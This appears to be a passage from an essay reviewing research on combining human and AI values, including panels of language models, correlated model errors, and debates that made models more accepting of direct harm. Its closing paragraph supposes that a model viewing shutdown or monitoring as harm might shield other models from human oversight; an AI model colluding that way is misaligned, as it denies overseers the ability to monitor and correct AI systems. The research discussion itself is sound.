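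Their evidence is that harmful preferences are common. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. They also estimate that well over two billion adults reject homosexuality. A model that faithfully represented everyone would have to represent these views too.

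One objection Kazeev and Phan address is that a floor lacks the democratic legitimacy of publicly negotiated values. They reply that majorities have often supported discrimination, and that ordinary preference training isn't very democratic either, because it reflects whichever raters a company hired. Another objection is that the floor is a product of Western culture. They accept that it comes from a particular tradition, but argue that its standards can be tested without relying on public opinion, by checking accuracy against facts and competence against outcomes.

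Supporters of pluralism can accept some limits. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to exclude unsafe answers, so part of the dispute is over whether the limits or the representation of different views should come first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the affected parties negotiate the standards. Kazeev and Phan worry that parties with harmful values could agree on standards that endorse those values.

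The proposed floor would do little for many outsiders. An accurate, honest and law-abiding model could competently design a battery-cage farm wherever such farms are legal. Kazeev and Phan even list growth versus conservation among the legitimate disagreements above the floor. Their standards might rule out advice to hit children because hitting harms children's development, but the law in more than 130 jurisdictions would not. Protecting hens would require a further rule about hens, which can't be derived from accuracy or honesty.

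### Agreement that decides nothing

A model can also avoid conflict by giving an answer too vague for anyone to dislike. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, warns that models may settle on "safe abstractions that avoid deciding whose interests must yield". An answer that acknowledges every perspective and recommends compromise may sound wise without containing any view about what is fair.

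The Borda count could encourage such answers. Suppose 45% of raters want a chatbot to recommend banning cages, 45% want it to defend them, and 10% want it to recommend "balancing animal welfare and affordability". The first two groups both rank balance second, and the third splits evenly over which of the other answers to rank second. When balance is compared with either alternative, 55% of raters prefer balance, so its Borda count is 55%, while the other two answers score 47.5% each. The answer that only a tenth of raters like best therefore gets the highest score. Pooling could produce the problem Neuman describes in this way, but the example doesn't show that it explains any current model's behaviour.

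People who truly agree on a value may still disagree about a decision. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a factory that pollutes a region but provides jobs there. People can defend or oppose the factory by appealing to the same value, the good of the community.

The same is true of a principle against cruelty to animals. To find out whether it protects hens, a tester would have to ask the chatbot how much space each hen should get and who should pay for it.

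## Groups of AI models deciding together

So far the values being combined have been people's, even where a model stood in for them. Several AI models might also combine their own views by voting on a question, averaging their ratings, or discussing it until they agree. If a company used such a panel to review farming policies, the outcome for hens would depend on how much weight the models gave to hens' interests and on how the panel combined the models' views.

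AI models can be far more alike than people. Many learn from much the same text, and developers train them in similar ways. People who grow up together share blind spots too, but a panel of models could easily be ten copies of the same model.

### How many views ten models supply

Suppose nine AI models vote on whether a dam would harm fish downstream, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. Now suppose that on half of such questions they all give the same answer because they learned it from the same sources, and that this answer is also right 70% of the time. If they judge the other half independently, the majority is right on 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 90% = 80% of questions. Even a million models would get only 85% right, because adding models doesn't improve accuracy on the questions where they all give the same answer.

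Averaging ratings has a similar limit. If the errors in every pair of n ratings have a correlation of ρ, the average is only as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ratings. With ρ = 0.5, ten models are as accurate as about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more models can't raise that number above two.

The loss may be greater for beings that models seldom mention. If each of ten models has a 10% chance of mentioning the effect on fish, at least one will mention it 65% of the time when they answer independently, but only 10% of the time when they all answer alike.

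AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On average, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

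Models' moral judgments also seem to be correlated, though there is no answer key to check them against. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) compared ten leading models' judgments of single acts with their judgments of people who had done two of those acts. The models did not simply add up their judgments of the two acts, and they departed from the sum in similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.565. If a panel's errors were that closely correlated, ten models would be worth about 1.6 independent ones. But all ten gave extra weight to the more extreme act, which may be good moral judgment rather than a shared error.

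Averaging can also make models look more alike than they are. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), researchers averaged each model's choices over different levels of severity and orders of presentation. Four of the five models then appeared to have consistent and similar rankings of moral principles, but the researchers concluded that the averaging had created this apparent hierarchy.

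### Similar answers to open questions

Jiang and colleagues argued in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that different models give similar answers even when a question has many good ones. They had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time and reported that the answers formed two main clusters: time as a river and time as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers and the weaver in only 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Many rarer images also appeared, such as a glacier and a candle. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

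They dispute the measurements too. Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but 20% to 32% of response pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8, merely because they answered the same prompt. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the convergence. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, so it remains unclear whether models are more alike than people.

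Metaphors about time reveal little about moral views. But if models' answers about whom a policy affects are distributed the same way, most will name the same few groups and an occasional one will name fish. A majority vote would then exclude fish, while a panel that collected every suggestion before voting would at least consider them. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so a panel's designer has some control over the range of suggestions.

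### A shift towards sacrificing one person

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian and colleagues tested whether discussion makes models more accepting of harming one person to benefit others, as it had in some human groups. They used GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and three models from the Qwen family. Each model judged dilemmas alone and in groups. In the groups, two or three copies of the same model discussed each dilemma for six rounds, aiming for consensus, and then gave private ratings. The scale ran from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

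In "personal" dilemmas, someone harms the victim directly. For example, a doctor considers poisoning a patient who plans to infect others with a deadly disease. In the "impersonal" version, the doctor would press a hospital override that ends the patient's life.

Groups of models rated direct harm as more acceptable than single models did. Their odds of giving a rating above any given point were about 1.9 times as high (0.64 on a log-odds scale). If a model alone rated a killing at 4 or more 30% of the time, its groups would do so about 45% of the time. Keshmirian and colleagues found no detectable shift for impersonal dilemmas (−0.02). Estimates varied widely between models.

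| Model | Shift in groups (log-odds) | Odds of a higher rating, compared with the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 times |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 times |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 times |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 times |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 times |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 times |

GPT-4.1's shift appeared only in groups of more than two. All six models started on the disapproving side, with average solo ratings of direct harm between 2.66 and 3.56.

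One published discussion suggests how ratings can climb. Two copies of a model considered a parent who must hand over one child for fatal experiments or lose both. The first copy rated handing over a child at 2. The ratings never fell over the next 11 turns, and both copies finished at 6. One then gave a private rating of 7. In each turn, the copy mostly praised the previous turn and found new reasons to sympathise with the parent. More broadly, a program that labels emotions in text classed 33% of group arguments as approving, compared with 12% of solo ones.

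Copies of one model begin with nearly the same values, so these groups mainly tested the effect of discussion. Further tests combined different models, and these pairs shifted away from sacrifice by 0.30, whereas pairs of copies shifted towards it by 0.29. But the figure for pairs of different-sized models was 1.40, apparently a large shift towards sacrifice, so variety alone does not prevent that shift.

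The models' assigned outlooks also mattered. When the researchers told both members of a pair to reason from moral rules, the pair still became more accepting of sacrifice than in its first round (by 0.38). Pairs with one rule-follower and one utilitarian became less accepting (by 0.32). A single model defending a rule can evidently influence another, at least when there are only two.

### Less protection, but perhaps not more equal weight

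The experiment gives good evidence that discussion among copies weakens the victim's protection when the harm is direct. It is much less clear whether discussion also makes models weigh people more equally. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that models shift for different reasons, some because they pay less attention to moral rules and others because they become more impartial.

The evidence that groups of models show more impartial concern is inconsistent. Keshmirian and colleagues used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures impartial concern separately from willingness to harm. They report that impartial concern rose in groups when they pooled all the models, but when they analyzed each model separately, the estimated change was negative for five of the six, and significantly so for three. The evidence that willingness to harm rose is stronger, with significant increases in five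 of the six models.

An early version of the paper described GPT-4.1 groups as more willing to break a rule when the gain was large, while a later summary described them as more impartial. Llama 3.3 groups became more accepting of even some choices with the worst outcomes, which looks more like a general rise in tolerance than concern for total welfare.

None of this shows how groups of models would treat animals or future people, because the dilemmas involve conflicts between people. As with human groups, focusing more on total benefits could help some outsiders, but tolerating more harm would not. The six models are also several generations old.

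### Who gives way in a discussion

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) studied how groups of different models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) assigned blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose disputes on which human commenters had disagreed most.

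In one format, two models gave verdicts at the same time. If the verdicts differed, each model received the other's reasons and gave another verdict, for up to four rounds.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Never agreed | Changed first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| Gemini and GPT-4.1 | 53.6% | 17.4% | Gemini 41.2%, GPT-4.1 0.6% |

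These are shares of all 1,000 disputes, including those where the first verdicts matched and there was no disagreement to resolve. When Gemini and GPT-4.1 disagreed at first, Gemini changed its verdict almost nine times in ten.

GPT-4.1's behaviour reversed when the models spoke in turn. When Claude went first, its debates with GPT-4.1 ended in immediate agreement nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 went first. In a statistical model of all the debates, each verdict that GPT-4.1 had seen in the same round multiplied its odds of giving that verdict by 9.2. The figure was 5.2 for Gemini and almost exactly 1 for Claude, where 1 means no effect.

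A model that spoke up for an outsider could therefore persuade the group or fail to, depending on when it spoke. Collecting every verdict before any model sees another's would remove the advantage of speaking order, though a model that never changes its verdict might still prevail in later rounds.

Each forum post gives one person's side of a dispute, but the outcome also matters to the people who are absent. GPT-4.1 cleared the poster in about 79% to 85% of its first verdicts, while Claude and Gemini did so in 51% to 56%. When Claude and Gemini adopted GPT-4.1's verdict, they would often have moved towards favouring the poster over the absent person.

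Sachdeva and van Nuenen also tracked which values the models cited. GPT-4.1 stressed personal autonomy, boundaries and honest communication more than the others did, while Claude and Gemini stressed empathetic dialogue. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's values on personal liberty after changing their verdicts. The values GPT-4.1 most often adopted were empathy and understanding. In debates that began with disagreement and reached consensus, the overlap between the two models' cited values rose by 30% to 60%.

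Sachdeva and van Nuenen treat the values a model adopts as a rough guide to which values were most convincing. But they counted a value as adopted only when a model changed its verdict, and GPT-4.1 hardly ever did in this format. Its values may have spread because it seldom changed its verdict rather than because autonomy was the better argument. None of the values concerned who should count morally, so the study does not show whether the models' moral concern widened or narrowed.

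### When the group differs from its members

A weighted average of members' views must fall within the range of those views, but a group whose members interact can end up outside that range. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied copies of one model playing a simple game. Two copies at a time each chose one of two words and scored points if the words matched. Each copy remembered its last five encounters.

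Playing the game could strengthen or reverse a preference that individual copies had, or create one where they had none. Llama 3.1, for example, leaned towards "straight" over "gay" when it chose alone, but groups of six or more settled on "gay". Larger groups were also more predictable. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the words, every group that agreed settled on the same word.

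The choice of a word harms nobody, so the study provides little direct evidence about moral concern. But it shows that testing one model is not enough to predict what many copies of it will agree on. If a model gives hens some weight when tested alone, a group of its copies could still give them none, or the reverse.

### Panels of different models

Copies of one AI model may favor the same option even when told to hold different values. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) ran 120 simulated policy deliberations on child welfare and housing. Seven small models, with assigned values such as security, pragmatism or simplicity, read a debate and ranked three options. Using different models instead of copies cut the concentration of first choices on a single option from 70.9% to 46.1% on child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% on housing.

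More disagreement does not always mean better representation, though. Three evaluators had the same instruction to prioritise security. According to a stronger model that checked their reasoning, one followed this instruction almost perfectly, while another often drifted towards arguments about performance. Some of the added variety may therefore have come from models failing to represent the values they were given.

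Mixing models can also lower quality. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* reports that combining several answers from the best model did 6.6% better on a general chatbot benchmark than combining answers from different models. This supports using copies of the best model when one answer is clearly better than another, but it is a weak reason to do so when the panel is meant to notice whose interests everyone else has overlooked.

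Sela measured the spread of votes but not whether the chosen policy served the children it affected. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published test of whether a panel of models protects animals or future people better than its members do alone. Researchers could run one by using existing animal welfare benchmarks to score each model separately and then the panel's joint answers under several aggregation rules.

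The closest evidence comes from models acting individually, with other AI systems as the outsiders. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) examined how five recent models treated other models. In one setting, a model had to design an experiment that gave another model an impossible task, and nobody asked for safeguards. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the subject a way to leave in 29% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 18%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2%.

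In all the settings, Claude and Gemini treated models from their own family better than others, while Grok 4.3 treated its own family worse. Cassel and colleagues do not know why, and they stress that considerate behaviour need not come from concern for the recipient. But if these differences carry over to joint decisions, a panel's treatment of other AI systems will depend on which companies' models are on it. More consideration could also be risky, because a model that treats shutdown or monitoring as a harm may have a reason to shield other models from human oversight.
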